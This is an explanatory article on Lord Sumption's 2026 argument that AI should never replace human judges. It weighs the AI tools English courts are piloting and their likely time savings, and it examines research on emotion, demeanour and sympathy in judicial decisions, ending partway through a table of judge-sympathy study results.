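# Lord Sumption's argument that AI should never replace human judges

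## What did Lord Sumption say about AI and judges?

In June 2026 Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, published an article in *The Daily Telegraph* about how courts use artificial intelligence. He argued that AI can help judges manage information but should never displace the human work of judging. His reasons concern what AI lacks, what a judge does, and how the public would react to a decision made by a machine. He also doubted that AI would transform the courts, and he asked them to be open about using it.

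The quotations below and the outline of Lord Sumption's reasoning come from Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, a two-minute summary dated 10 June 2026. Irish Legal News ran almost the same text under the same headline. A day earlier, Stevens (2026) reported in *David Lammy to roll out 'AI legal assistants'* that the Justice Secretary planned to announce AI assistants for the Crown Court. Neither summary presents Lord Sumption's article as a reply to that plan.

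Jonathan Sumption taught history for four years as a fellow of Magdalen College, Oxford, before joining the Bar in 1975. He became Queen's Counsel, a senior rank of barrister, in 1986. The UK Supreme Court's short biography, *Lord Sumption*, lists a practice that ranged from commercial and competition law to constitutional law, and several judicial posts from 1992 onwards, including seats on the appeal courts of Jersey and Guernsey. None of these posts was full-time. He joined the Supreme Court in January 2012 and was the first barrister in more than fifty years to go straight from practice to the country's highest court, according to UKSC Blog's *Profiles*. He served until December 2018. He has also written a five-volume history of the Hundred Years' War.

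Lord Sumption now defends the moral side of judging, but outside the law he is probably best known for arguing that judges decide too much. He made that case in the 2019 Reith Lectures, an annual series of BBC radio talks, and then in a book published the same year, *Trials of the State*. Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, read it as arguing that the courts owe the political process much more respect than they have lately shown it.

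His career also affects how much weight his testimony deserves. The Supreme Court hears arguments on points of law and almost never hears witnesses. Most of his judging therefore involved little direct contact with the people whose lives a trial judge has to understand, though he will have met many of them as an advocate and a part-time judge.

### What judges decide, and what a language model does

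When a landlord asks the County Court to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, the judge first finds the facts, such as what rent fell due, what the tenant paid and whether the landlord gave proper notice. The judge then identifies the law, in this case a list of statutory grounds for possession. If the landlord proves some of these grounds, the court must order the tenant out. On others, it may do so only if eviction is reasonable. The judge then has discretion to weigh the circumstances and choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, the tenant may have been ill, or may have found work and offered to pay off the arrears weekly. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that both sides know why they won or lost and an appeal court can check the decision. Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, describes the same framework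 in *Without Fear or Favour* (2026). She writes that judges decide on the evidence in court and the relevant law, and that appeals exist to correct their errors.

The Crown Court tries serious crimes such as murder, rape, robbery and large frauds. If the defendant pleads not guilty, a jury usually decides whether the prosecution has proved its case, while the judge rules on the law, controls the trial and passes any sentence, with wide discretion over the punishment. The County Court hears most civil claims, including debts, personal injuries, broken contracts and housing disputes. Its judges normally sit without a jury and decide the whole case alone, often for litigants in person, people who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. Lord Briggs (2026), a serving Supreme Court justice, expects the civil courts to face a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized cases from such litigants as AI spreads,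 and many of these would presumably go to the County Court.

The AI at issue is mostly the large language model, which learns from text and generates text in response. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini run on such models. In *Intelligence v Independence*, the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg quotes Sharp's account of how they work. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a set of numbers. It calculates how the tokens in a passage relate to one another and then uses patterns in its training data to compute which token is likely to come next. After "the tenant owes three months'", it gives "rent" a high probability. It builds an answer by adding a token and repeating the calculation. Developers shape the output further, for example by training the model on people's ratings of its answers or by connecting it to a search tool.

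Sharp warns that the result can be fluent and false. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination, and the notorious legal example is a precedent that does not exist. She adds that when a model explains its answer afterwards, the explanation need not be the real reason for it, which is a problem in a profession that depends on giving reasons. She also holds that these models do not reason as judges do. That may be right, but how a model works does not settle how good its results are. A system that predicts tokens might still reach the same outcomes as a careful judge, and we can only find out how often by testing it.

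Sumption's argument depends on what the judge does with AI's output. In an AI-assisted decision, the judge decides after using AI to find, summarise, check or draft material. In an AI-made decision, an AI system determines the outcome, whether or not a human signs it off. If a judge approves a machine's ruling without thinking about the merits, the decision is still AI-made. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (April 2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), similarly distinguished decisions "informed" by AI from decisions "taken" by it. Briggs likewise separates AI that assists judges from AI that replaces them.

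English judges who have discussed their use of AI have described it as assistance. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom*, a survey of AI in the criminal process, finds that courts use it for case management and, increasingly, for legal research, analysis and drafting. It also reports that in September 2025 an English judge disclosed for the first time that AI had helped produce a judgment. According to Scottish Legal News, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support the work of the courts but not to replace judicial decision-making. The judiciary has therefore since adopted Sumption's main claim as its written position, though whether his reasons are strong enough to sustain that position is a harder question.

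### The argument

Sumption thinks AI can be invaluable in guiding judges through vast quantities of material, above all in complex fraud cases. Such a case may depend on a handful of transfers somewhere in years of emails, bank statements and company accounts, and finding them is slow work that requires few of the qualities of a good judge. But he also thinks this usefulness makes AI's dangers easy to overlook.

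Lord Sumption thinks the chief danger is that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", including with "their failings and their follies". "Artificial intelligence is not human intelligence", he writes. The evidence needed to assess his claim about empathy depends on what he means by the word. If he means sharing another person's feelings, the claim comes close to one about consciousness, and no test of a model's rulings would settle it. If he means understanding what people feel and how they come to go wrong, researchers can test it, for example by giving judges and models the same case and seeing whether the models notice what a humane judge would. His talk of failings and follies fits the second meaning at least as well as the first.

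Sumption argues that "what judges do cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic" and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". Lawyers will recognise the role of impression from cases like the famous one Sumption himself won in 2012 for the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich. The two sides disputed what people had said to each other years before, and with little written evidence, the judge had to decide whom to believe.

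Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on the existence of language models. The evidence for them comes from judgments, the rules that give judges discretion, and studies of how judges decide. But evidence that judges respond emotionally doesn't show that they should. Someone who regards emotion as a source of error could accept that judges feel it and conclude, contrary to Sumption, that a decision-maker without it would be fairer.

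Sumption's argument also depends on both claims, that AI has no empathy and that judges need it. If a judge could do the job just as well without empathy, AI's lack of it would be no objection to an AI judge. There also wouldn't be much of an objection if judging does need empathy but a model can supply something that serves as well. Sumption concludes that judging is "an inherently human business" because "the work of a judge can never be impersonal". Both claims have to be strong to support "never", since a weakness in the models of 2026 would not on its own rule out AI judges in the future.

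Lord Sumption allows AI-assisted decisions, but he argues that courts should check AI-generated material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy. Checking for nuance is harder than checking a citation, which anyone with access to a law library can do by looking up the case. A summary of a witness statement may leave out the witness's hesitation, or the one sentence that puts a theft in a different light. To notice, somebody has to read the statement itself, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

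That may be part of why he expects ministers to be "disappointed" by the scale of the gains, although Scottish Legal News does not give his reasons. Vos is more optimistic about the technology's reach, and told his audience in Edinburgh that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work. Both men could be right, because a tool can be used everywhere and still save little time. Testing Sumption's forecast would require comparing how long preparation, hearings and judgments take with and without the tools.

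Sumption also thinks confidence in the courts depends on human decision-makers. "People will not accept adverse decisions which seem to come from a machine", he writes, as readily as they accept them from a person. He does not go so far as to predict that losing parties would refuse to obey a machine. This argument is about how losing parties react, so it does not depend on how well AI can judge cases. The obvious way to test it is with experiments that give people the same bad news and vary only who or what decided it.

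The word "seem", however, extends the worry to AI-assisted decisions, because a losing party who suspects that a model wrote the judgment may react badly even if the judge did all the deciding. The worry is also in tension with his last demand, that courts must be transparent about any use of AI. This is a rule he wants courts to follow, so evidence bears on it only indirectly, through its effects. "Any use" is broad enough to cover a search tool or a summary, and telling the losing party about the summary might make the decision seem to come from a machine. Sumption could reply that people would trust a court even less if they found out later that it had hidden its use of AI. That seems plausible to me as a guess about litigants, but it is one more prediction about the public that somebody would have to test.

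## What can AI do for judges, and how much time will it save the courts?

Sumption praises AI as a way of managing material, but he also predicts that ministers will be disappointed. Both views can be right if the tools work well on tasks that were never the main cause of delay. One way to check this is to follow an imaginary case in which three directors stand trial for selling shares in a property fund that did not exist. The police have collected 400,000 emails, bank records and spreadsheets, the prosecution relies on 60 witnesses, and the trial will last five months.

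### What each tool does

A summarising tool can condense each document, such as each of the 60 witness statements, into a few paragraphs. The judge can use these summaries to see which witnesses describe the same meeting, or whose evidence the defence will probably accept. The judge can check a point in a summary against the matching passage in the statement, but has to read the whole statement to find anything the summary left out. The tool therefore saves most time when it helps the judge decide what to read first. *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the official guidance to judges treats AI as potentially helpful for summarising long texts but warns against using it for legal research.

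A model builds a chronology by reading the emails and bank records and producing a table with a date, an event and the source document in each row. This may be the most useful thing AI can do in a fraud case, where a director's guilt can depend on whether he saw one email before he sent another. The source in each row makes checking quick, but two kinds of error are easy to miss. The model may confuse the date of an email with the date of the meeting it describes. It may also enter a disputed event as a fact, such as "director approves transfer" when the director's defence is that somebody else used his login.

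In a jury trial, the police and the lawyers do much of this reading, and the jury decides whom to believe. Under the plans in the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026), a judge could soon hear technical and lengthy fraud cases of this kind without a jury. The judge would then have to find the facts and give reasons for those findings, so a misleading summary could directly affect the verdict.

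Transcription tools turn recordings of hearings or a judge's dictated notes into text. With a daily transcript, the judge in the fraud trial could find what the fund's accountant said about a transfer three months earlier without searching through notebooks. The judge would still need to listen to the recording wherever the exact words matter, since "fifteen thousand" and "fifty thousand" sound alike and people in court talk over one another. Sir Colin Birss, who has since succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls, has worked on an in-house tool with HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts. He thinks it could make a big difference in every court and tribunal, according to the New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026).

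Birss also described how judges use AI to anonymise judgments, mostly in family cases. The judge writes the judgment as usual, the tool suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Names are easy to remove, but other details can identify someone when combined. If a judgment leaves out a girl's name but mentions her village, her rare illness and her father's job as the only vet for miles, a neighbour could work out who she is. Birss calls this "jigsaw identification", and some judges have said that the tool found risky combinations that were not obvious things to redact. The judge still has to look for clues the tool missed and check that the cuts have not removed a fact the reasoning depends on.

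Birss uploads his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies. In the fraud case, for example, the sentencing remarks might put the investors' losses at £4.2 million on one page and £2.4 million on another. Birss said in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) that the tool is not always right but often shows him where he could be clearer. This looks like one of the safer uses, because the judge has already decided the case and can assess each suggestion against his own written reasons. It probably doesn't save much time, though. Birss accepts that a judicial assistant could do a similar job, more slowly. For a judge who has no assistant, the check is an extra step that improves the judgment, a benefit that a minister would miss by counting only hours saved.

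Listing means deciding which case a court hears, when and in which room. J-AI, the listing assistant that HMCTS is testing, uses case data to flag cases that may need a judge's attention before they can move forward. It also helps with scheduling. Suppose the defence accountant's report in the fraud case is six weeks late. If nobody notices, the jurors and witnesses will set aside five months for a trial that cannot start, and the courtroom may stand empty while staff look for another case. An early warning lets the judge set a deadline for the report or bring another trial forward.

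Somebody has to check that the data are up to date before acting on the warning, since the report may have arrived that morning. The judge also has to decide which case should go first. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) describes a new National Listing Framework, in force since 1 October, that makes the human impact of delay the core principle for setting priorities. It also requires staff to meet prosecutors three weeks before the week of a trial to review whether each case is ready. J-AI could give them a better list to work from at that meeting, but missing paperwork has little to do with whether a pensioner who lost her savings should wait longer than a victim of assault.

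### What ministers announced and what courts have received

David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary, set out the first plans in February 2026. HMCTS would trial J-AI, which draws on technology the NHS uses to cut waiting times, and roll it out nationally if the pilot succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* also lists more transcription of hearings, pilots for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, and more than £12 million in extra funding for the ministry's AI unit. Legal Cheek (2026) also reports plans for tools to anonymise material and summarise judgments. Lammy acknowledged in a statement to Parliament that listing is the judiciary's responsibility and that the government's role is to support it (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

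By April, judges already had two secure AI systems: a version of Microsoft Copilot open to all of them and another that HMCTS and the ministry had developed in-house. But in a plan from that month, HMCTS (2026) still described transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation as uses it was "exploring".

On 9 June Lammy announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court to help with research and case analysis. Officials called them digital paralegals, and ministers believed they could save thousands of hours of preparation, Scottish Legal News reported. The ministry said that AI would play no part in judicial decisions. The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) describes the technology as "yet to be developed", and the Law Gazette found that the ministry had no date for introducing it. The government's press release, *AI tech ambition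 to deliver smarter justice for victims*, also said that judges were planning to use a tool, probably J-AI, to identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings together.

The most striking time saving in the June announcement is for probation officers, not judges. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes meetings with offenders, and the ministry said it could free up the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year. This estimate of future savings is unclear, because it comes to 450,000 hours if a calendar day means 24 hours, but about 140,000 if it means a working day of seven and a half hours. The trials give a better idea of the effect. Lammy said the tool had saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. That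 is about ten minutes a meeting, which is believable for officers who used to type up handwritten notes.

Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Tribunals are trialling a similar tool for their case notes. It may save them at least as much time per hearing as it saves probation officers per meeting, since hearings can last much longer. But a probation officer mostly needs a record of what people said in the meeting, while a judge still has to decide the case and write the reasons.

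Progress since June has been modest, at least in public. In July the Judiciary of England and Wales was still working with HMCTS to "explore" AI for listing decisions. Canadian Lawyer's *UK's new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence* reports that Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, has confirmed that courts in Preston and Isleworth are piloting a listing tool. In September she said that her department was adopting transcription and case summarisation tools for judges. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), published in October, announced £17.4 million to pilot first hearings by video link from police stations and up to £5 million for staff who keep cases on track. It mentioned no AI tool for judges.

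No evaluation of the court pilots seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked in June for thorough evaluations and for the ministry to publish them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary promised "robust testing" in its October position statement. Until someone publishes results, claims about how much time AI saves English judges, including Sumption's, are mostly forecasts.

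### How much time could judges gain?

Without results to draw on, an example with invented numbers can show what the gain depends on. Suppose that reading takes 30% of a judge's time and that AI halves it. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 + 15 = 85, so the judge's output rises by about 18%. If the judge has to spend five of the 15 saved hours checking the tool's work, the gain falls to 11%. Even a tool that did all the reading instantly and perfectly would raise output by at most 43%, because the other 70 hours of work would remain. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

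In the fraud trial the gain is even smaller. Suppose the judge spends 20 days reading, 100 in court and 10 writing jury directions and sentencing remarks. Halving the reading would cut the total from 130 days to 120, raising the judge's output by about 8%. So AI may free only a small share of the judge's time in the type of case where Sumption finds it most useful, because it doesn't shorten the time witnesses take to answer questions.

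This may underestimate the benefits. Judges often take notes while a witness talks, and barristers slow down to let them, so a reliable live transcript could shorten the hearing itself. A good chronology might also help the two sides agree on most of the facts before the trial, so the prosecution might need 30 witnesses instead of 60. These savings could easily exceed the time saved on reading. But they depend on how the lawyers use the tools, and defence lawyers may have good reasons to dispute facts that look settled in a chronology.

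A more basic problem with the 18% is that a judge who finishes reading early can only start another trial if a courtroom is free and barristers are available for both sides. If two-thirds of the freed time is wasted because they aren't, output rises by only 6%. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a year, finishes 980 and has a backlog of 650. It would halve that backlog in a little over two years if output rose by the full 18%, but would need more than eight years if it rose by 6%.

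The Crown Court had a backlog of about 80,200 cases at the end of December 2025, and the magistrates' courts had another 379,400. By October 2026 the Ministry of Justice put the Crown Court backlog at nearly 81,000, a record, and almost a third of those cases had been waiting for a year or longer.

Official accounts of how this happened give little attention to slow reading by judges. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, mainly blames "sustained underinvestment" over many years. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, also names chronic underfunding as the main cause. Russell Webster's *Justice delayed is justice denied* (2026) adds that, in Leveson's view, a shortage of experienced lawyers makes matters worse. AI cannot repair court buildings, and ministers have not proposed using it as a defence lawyer. It could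 help more with the growing complexity of criminal law and procedure, another cause described in Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026). One of his examples is the rules on disclosing material that the prosecution does not plan to use. To comply with them in our fraud case, the police and prosecutors, again rather than the judge, have to go through most of the 400,000 documents.

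Unlike the other tools, the listing tool, J-AI, works directly on the bottleneck. When a trial collapses on its first morning, the court loses the room, the judge and the barristers for at least part of the day. J-AI might prevent some of those collapses. I think this makes it the most promising of these tools for reducing the backlog, although it does nothing that resembles judging. How much it helps will depend on why trials fail. It can warn that a report is late, but it can't do much about a double-booked barrister when no other is available.

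Leveson has high hopes for AI, but Yates (2026), in *Reviewing The Leveson Review Part II*, calls his optimism unjustified and sees a worrying turn towards "techno-optimism" in criminal justice reform. Vos predicted in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI would deliver justice faster and "at more proportionate cost". A gain of 6% to 18% would be enough to prove Vos right, but it might still disappoint a minister with 81,000 cases waiting. Sumption's forecast therefore looks sound to me in the Crown Court, at least for the tools that help judges read and write.

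Even if court backlogs fall, ministers may find it hard to tell how much AI contributed. *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (Lithgow, 2026) reports that Norris, who has replaced Lammy as Justice Secretary, expects backlogs to start falling in this Parliament. But the government has also lifted the cap on Crown Court sitting days this year, and it plans to let magistrates pass longer sentences so that they can deal with more cases.

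### Will new claims use up the gain?

These calculations all assume that the courts' workload stays the same. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) predicts a tsunami of claims that will upset this assumption. The cost of a lawyer has long kept people from pursuing smaller civil claims. Somebody with a grievance can now describe it to a chatbot in their own words and get a passable statement of claim, free or for a modest subscription. Briggs has tried asking a chatbot for legal advice himself. A chatbot's draft may contain hallucinations, and a good lawyer would write a better one, but it is enough for a litigant in person to start a case.

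Briggs welcomes this as good for access to justice, provided that the courts can cope. A model drafts a claim in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer to read it and reply, and longer still to decide the case. Hiring more of them would be expensive. Ten years ago the civil courts made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared during the pandemic, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will want to make up the difference while the criminal courts are in such trouble. He also rules out raising court fees to keep claims down. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals because they stopped people from bringing claims.

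The remaining option is for the courts to use AI themselves. Briggs agrees that it can summarise files, do initial research, check drafts and streamline case management. He thinks this will speed up "what is essentially still a human-run process" but won't raise productivity nearly enough to absorb the surge in claims. The invented numbers above support his view. If AI lets judges finish 18% more cases, an 18% rise in new claims uses up the whole gain.

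Increases on that scale do happen. *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026) reports official figures for employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers. New single claims rose by 28% while the number of cases completed fell by 6%, and the backlog of single claims reached a record 70,000. Nobody has shown that AI caused this rise, and claims can increase for many reasons, such as redundancies or new rights at work. The figures only show how quickly a rise in demand can exceed a moderate gain in efficiency.

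AI can also make cases longer. At the event where Birss described his own practice, Mr Justice Mellor, a High Court judge, spoke about Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who claimed to have invented bitcoin. Mellor said that a week before his trial, Wright produced a 700-page witness statement that he had "clearly" used AI to write. After losing, Wright filed 900 pages of grounds for appeal, citing many cases that did not exist. If AI halves the time a judge needs for each page but doubles the number of pages, the judge saves no time. Wright is an extreme example, and Birss said on the same panel that some AI-drafted documents are "quite cogently written". A clear claim from a litigant in person could take less time to read than a rambling one.

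The surge in claims is only a forecast, and Briggs doesn't put a figure on it. Some people who ask a chatbot for advice will learn that they have no case, and others may settle once both sides have a realistic estimate of what a court would award. I still expect the number of claims to rise, because cheap drafting removes an obstacle that stopped many people with good claims as well as bad ones. If Briggs is right about the scale, help with reading and drafting will not be enough, and courts will come under pressure to let AI decide some cases. Briggs thinks the public should make that choice.

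Even if most of these doubts are right, ministers have a reason to go ahead. In *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026), Sackman warns of a "two-tier system" in which big City law firms use the latest AI and then arrive at a court "stuck in the analogue age". If the people who bring cases can produce documents faster every year, a court that keeps its old methods will fall further behind. A tool could then be worth having even if the backlog never shrinks, because the backlog might have grown faster without it. Sackman has also said that technology is "not the silver bullet" and that the courts need investment and reform as well.

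This is a good argument for testing the tools, but it doesn't show which ones are worth funding. The same money could pay for more days in court or more staff, and Jeffery warned in June that technology cannot replace funding or people. A useful test in Preston and Isleworth would compare them with similar courts that lack the listing tool, and count how many trials started on the planned day and how many cases each court finished. Hours saved would be easier to measure, but they may not lead to more finished cases, because a judge can spend the saved time waiting for a barrister.

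## Is judging more than applying rules to facts?

A court gains little by deciding more cases if it decides them worse, and people disagree about what a good decision requires. Irish Legal News quotes Sumption as saying that judging "cannot be reduced to mere analytical logic". The opposing view, formalism, holds that judges should decide by the stated rule or precedent, without regard to sympathy or consequences in the case. If the law required courts to evict any tenant who owed at least three months' rent, a strict formalist would need only to establish that a tenant owed that much before ordering her out.

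The logic is valid, but it can't supply either premise. In the early twentieth century, a group of American lawyers called the legal realists went much further, arguing that judges often decide by hunch and look for a rule afterwards. *Blinking on the Bench* notes that the realists and their opponents argued for decades with little hard evidence on either side.

### Where the rules run out

Rules can fail to give an answer because it is unclear what their words cover. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park obviously covers a car, but it is hard to tell whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie asked American judges a harder question. A Peruvian man had bought a forged United States visa and pasted it into his genuine passport,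 and the judges had to decide whether he had forged an "identification card". The visa was fake, but the passport that identified him was real. Of the 491 judges who answered, 52% said he had forged one.

Legislators also often prefer a standard to a precise rule. "Do not drive above 30 miles an hour" is a rule that a camera can enforce, whereas "drive with reasonable care" is a standard, so somebody has to decide what a careful driver would have done on the same road in the same fog. Rules are easy to apply and their results are easy to predict, but a strict speed limit also penalises a man who speeds to hospital with a bleeding child. Under a standard, a judge can excuse him, but two judges may disagree about what was reasonable.

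The facts can be just as uncertain. If the tenant swears that she paid one month's rent in cash, and the landlord denies it, a judge can use logic to work out what follows from each version, but not to decide which to believe. Other decisions are openly discretionary. Appeal judges don't overturn one merely because they would have chosen differently. They ask whether the choice was outside the range open to a reasonable judge.

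These points show that judging is not pure deduction. They lend less support to Sumption's further claim that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". When the rules don't settle a case, a judge can still reason from the purpose of a statute, similar cases or statistics on reoffending, none of which requires much feeling. Whether judges should rely on emotion in such cases probably depends on the case.

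### An injury, a crime and a child

If a car hits another from behind at a red light and the driver in front suffers whiplash, regulations in England and Wales usually fix his compensation for pain by how long the symptoms last. When the tariff began in 2021, an injury lasting more than six and up to nine months was worth £840, and one lasting more than nine and up to twelve months £1,320. A court can add up to 20% in exceptional circumstances, but otherwise the judge just reads the figure from a table.

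The judge has to use judgement before applying the table. The driver says his neck hurt for eleven months, but he last mentioned it to his GP in the seventh month, and the medical report relies largely on his own account. The judge has to decide whether he is exaggerating, and £480 depends on the answer. Moral and emotional responses play almost no part in this decision, which helps explain why people who want machines to decide some cases often start with injury damages.

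Sentencing is different. In *Why Choose?*, Maroney (2015) imagines a drug addict who defrauded an elderly widow to pay for drugs. The widow lost her home, and she and her children describe the effects to the court in tears. The addict sincerely wants to recover, and treatment is much better outside prison than inside. If he goes to prison, his children will enter an underfunded care system.

Suppose an English sentencing guideline puts this crime at two years. The judge takes off three months for the offender's personal circumstances and then a third for an early guilty plea, which leaves 14 months. Taking off the third is arithmetic, but deciding on three months requires judgement. The judge must then choose between sending him to prison and suspending the sentence, so that he stays free if he accepts treatment and commits no further crime. Guidelines tell judges to weigh strong personal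 mitigation, the prospect of rehabilitation and the harm that prison would do to others against the need for punishment, but there is no formula for weighing a widow's home against the months a child would spend in care.

Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, thinks that a conscientious judge will feel pulled in several directions, and that each feeling comes with its own reasons. Pity for the children draws attention to a harm they did nothing to deserve, and anger on the widow's behalf draws attention to the undeserved harm to her. A judge who felt neither emotion could still list both harms. Sumption has to claim that such a judge would be more likely to misjudge how much those harms matter.

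Suppose two capable parents separate, and the mother takes a job 200 miles away. Their ten-year-old daughter says she wants to stay with her father, near her school and her grandparents. The Children Act 1989 makes the girl's welfare the court's paramount consideration. Its checklist includes her wishes, her needs and the likely effect of a change, but doesn't rank them, and there is no tariff or starting point. The judge has to predict how her life would go with each parent and decide which would be better for her, so the judge can deduce little from the rules beyond which questions to ask.

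This looks like Sumption's best case, but some parents would want less emotion in it. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos accepted that some people may prefer a machine to take the emotion out of child custody decisions. They may be thinking of a judge who dislikes the mother because she resembles his former wife. That kind of emotion is an error, but a judge may also sense that the girl chose her father because she is afraid he will be lonely, which is evidence about how much weight her stated wish deserves. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *What a difference a year makes*, Vos listed idiosyncrasy beside empathy and insight as human qualities that machines may never mimic completely, though a parent who lost custody because of a judge's idiosyncrasy would be unlikely to see it as an advantage.

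### Can judges trust their impressions?

English law has long given great weight to a trial judge's impression of the witnesses. Appeal courts rarely disturb a trial judge's findings of fact. According to Leggatt's *At a Glance keynote address*, the main reason has historically been that the trial judge saw the witnesses and the appeal judges did not. Senior judges have begun to doubt that reason. In a 2017 lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018), a judge who had sat in the Court of Appeal, the House of Lords and the Supreme Court wondered whether it was justified.

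Tom Bingham, later the country's most senior judge, had expressed similar doubts in his 1985 essay "The Judge as Juror". Civil Litigation Brief's *Lawyers litigation and memory III* (2017) reproduces his five tests for deciding whether a witness is lying. With the tenant who says she paid in cash, a judge would ask whether her account fits the undisputed evidence, such as a bank statement showing a withdrawal that morning, whether it is consistent with itself, and whether it matches what she said at other times, perhaps in a text to her sister. The judge might then consider whether she has been dishonest about unrelated matters, such as a job application. The last test is her demeanour, including whether she blushed or hesitated in the witness box. Mr Justice Warby said in a 2020 case that Bingham also considered it the least important, according to 33 Bedford Row's *The importance of contemporary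 documents*.

Later research gives even less support for judging honesty by demeanour. Before Lord Leggatt, a Supreme Court justice, lectured on the subject in 2022, 85% of an audience of 200 said demeanour was relevant to whether a witness was telling the truth. He then told them that people's impressions of truthfulness are barely better than chance, Legal Futures' *Leggatt* reports. For example, an honest tenant may stammer because she is afraid of losing her home, and a landlord who has often given evidence may lie calmly.

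A judge who could spot every liar would still have to deal with honest witnesses who misremember. Leggatt raised this problem as a High Court judge in 2013, in *Gestmin SGPS Sa v Credit Suisse (UK) Ltd and Another*, where an investor claimed that a bank had given it negligent advice about buying newly issued shares. In a passage reproduced as *Evidence based on recollection* (Leggatt, 2013), he wrote that people are unaware of how unreliable memories are, including their own. He concluded that in a commercial case a judge should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should work from the documents and known or probable facts.

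This account of fact-finding, which leaves almost no place for impression, is incomplete because documents have their own weaknesses. In his judgment against Craig Wright, the man who claimed to have invented bitcoin, Mr Justice Mellor accepted that documents from the time are usually far more reliable than oral evidence, and that demeanour is less reliable still (text reproduced by 3willows). But he also found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale. Many disputes also leave few documents, since couples, for example, don't usually keep records of their conversations at home. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial in *Kogan v Martin*, a dispute between former partners about who wrote a film script, partly because the trial judge had treated *Gestmin* as a general rule.

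In *Gestmin*, Leggatt still saw value in a different kind of impression. He thought that cross-examination helps a judge to test the documents and to gauge a witness's "personality, motivations and working practices", in the passage quoted in Deneys' *Evidence witness testimony and a caution*. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2023) gives the much older example of King Solomon, who relied on his wits and his understanding of human nature when two women claimed the same baby. He proposed to cut the child in two because he expected the real mother to give up her claim rather than let it die. He learned much more from this test than he would have from the women's demeanour.

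Sumption's word "impression" could refer to either skill. If he means reading honesty from a face or a voice, the research contradicts him, and a judge who worked only from a transcript might do better. His argument is stronger if he means a sense of what a frightened tenant or an ambitious banker would probably do. That kind of impression can be wrong too, but a judge can explain it in a judgment and an appeal court can check it. In the Abramovich case that Sumption won in 2012, the judge called Boris Berezovsky an unimpressive and unreliable witness. One of her reasons was that he contradicted his own earlier evidence, sometimes within minutes, which falls under Bingham's tests of consistency rather than his test of demeanour.

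### Does sympathy correct the law or bend it?

Judges usually deny that their feelings about the parties affect their rulings. The American judge Wistrich and two law professors tested this between 2008 and 2013 on about 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada. The judges read short written cases at training events, before they knew what the research was about. Each case had at least two versions, and each judge read one at random. The law was the same in every version, but the person it affected was more sympathetic in some than in others.

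| Question for the judges | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a forged visa into a real passport forgery of an identification card? | Father earning money for his daughter's liver transplant: 44% yes | Man hired to hunt down someone who stole from a drug cartel: 60% yes |
| Does a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest give a defence to possessing marijuana? | Accountant of 55, dying of bone cancer: 84% yes | Unemployed man of 19 with mild seizures: 54% yes |
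| Is it unlawful for a jail to strip-search every new prisoner? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% yes | Armed robber: 50% yes |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a credit card debt that the debtor could never repay? | Money spent visiting a mother with cancer: 52% yes | Money spent on a spring break holiday: 32% yes |
| Can the prosecution use drugs found after a disputed drug test? | Marijuana: 44% yes | Heroin: 55% yes |
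| How much should a polluter pay in punitive damages? | Polluter from the judge's own state: median $1 million | Polluter from another state: median $1.5 million |

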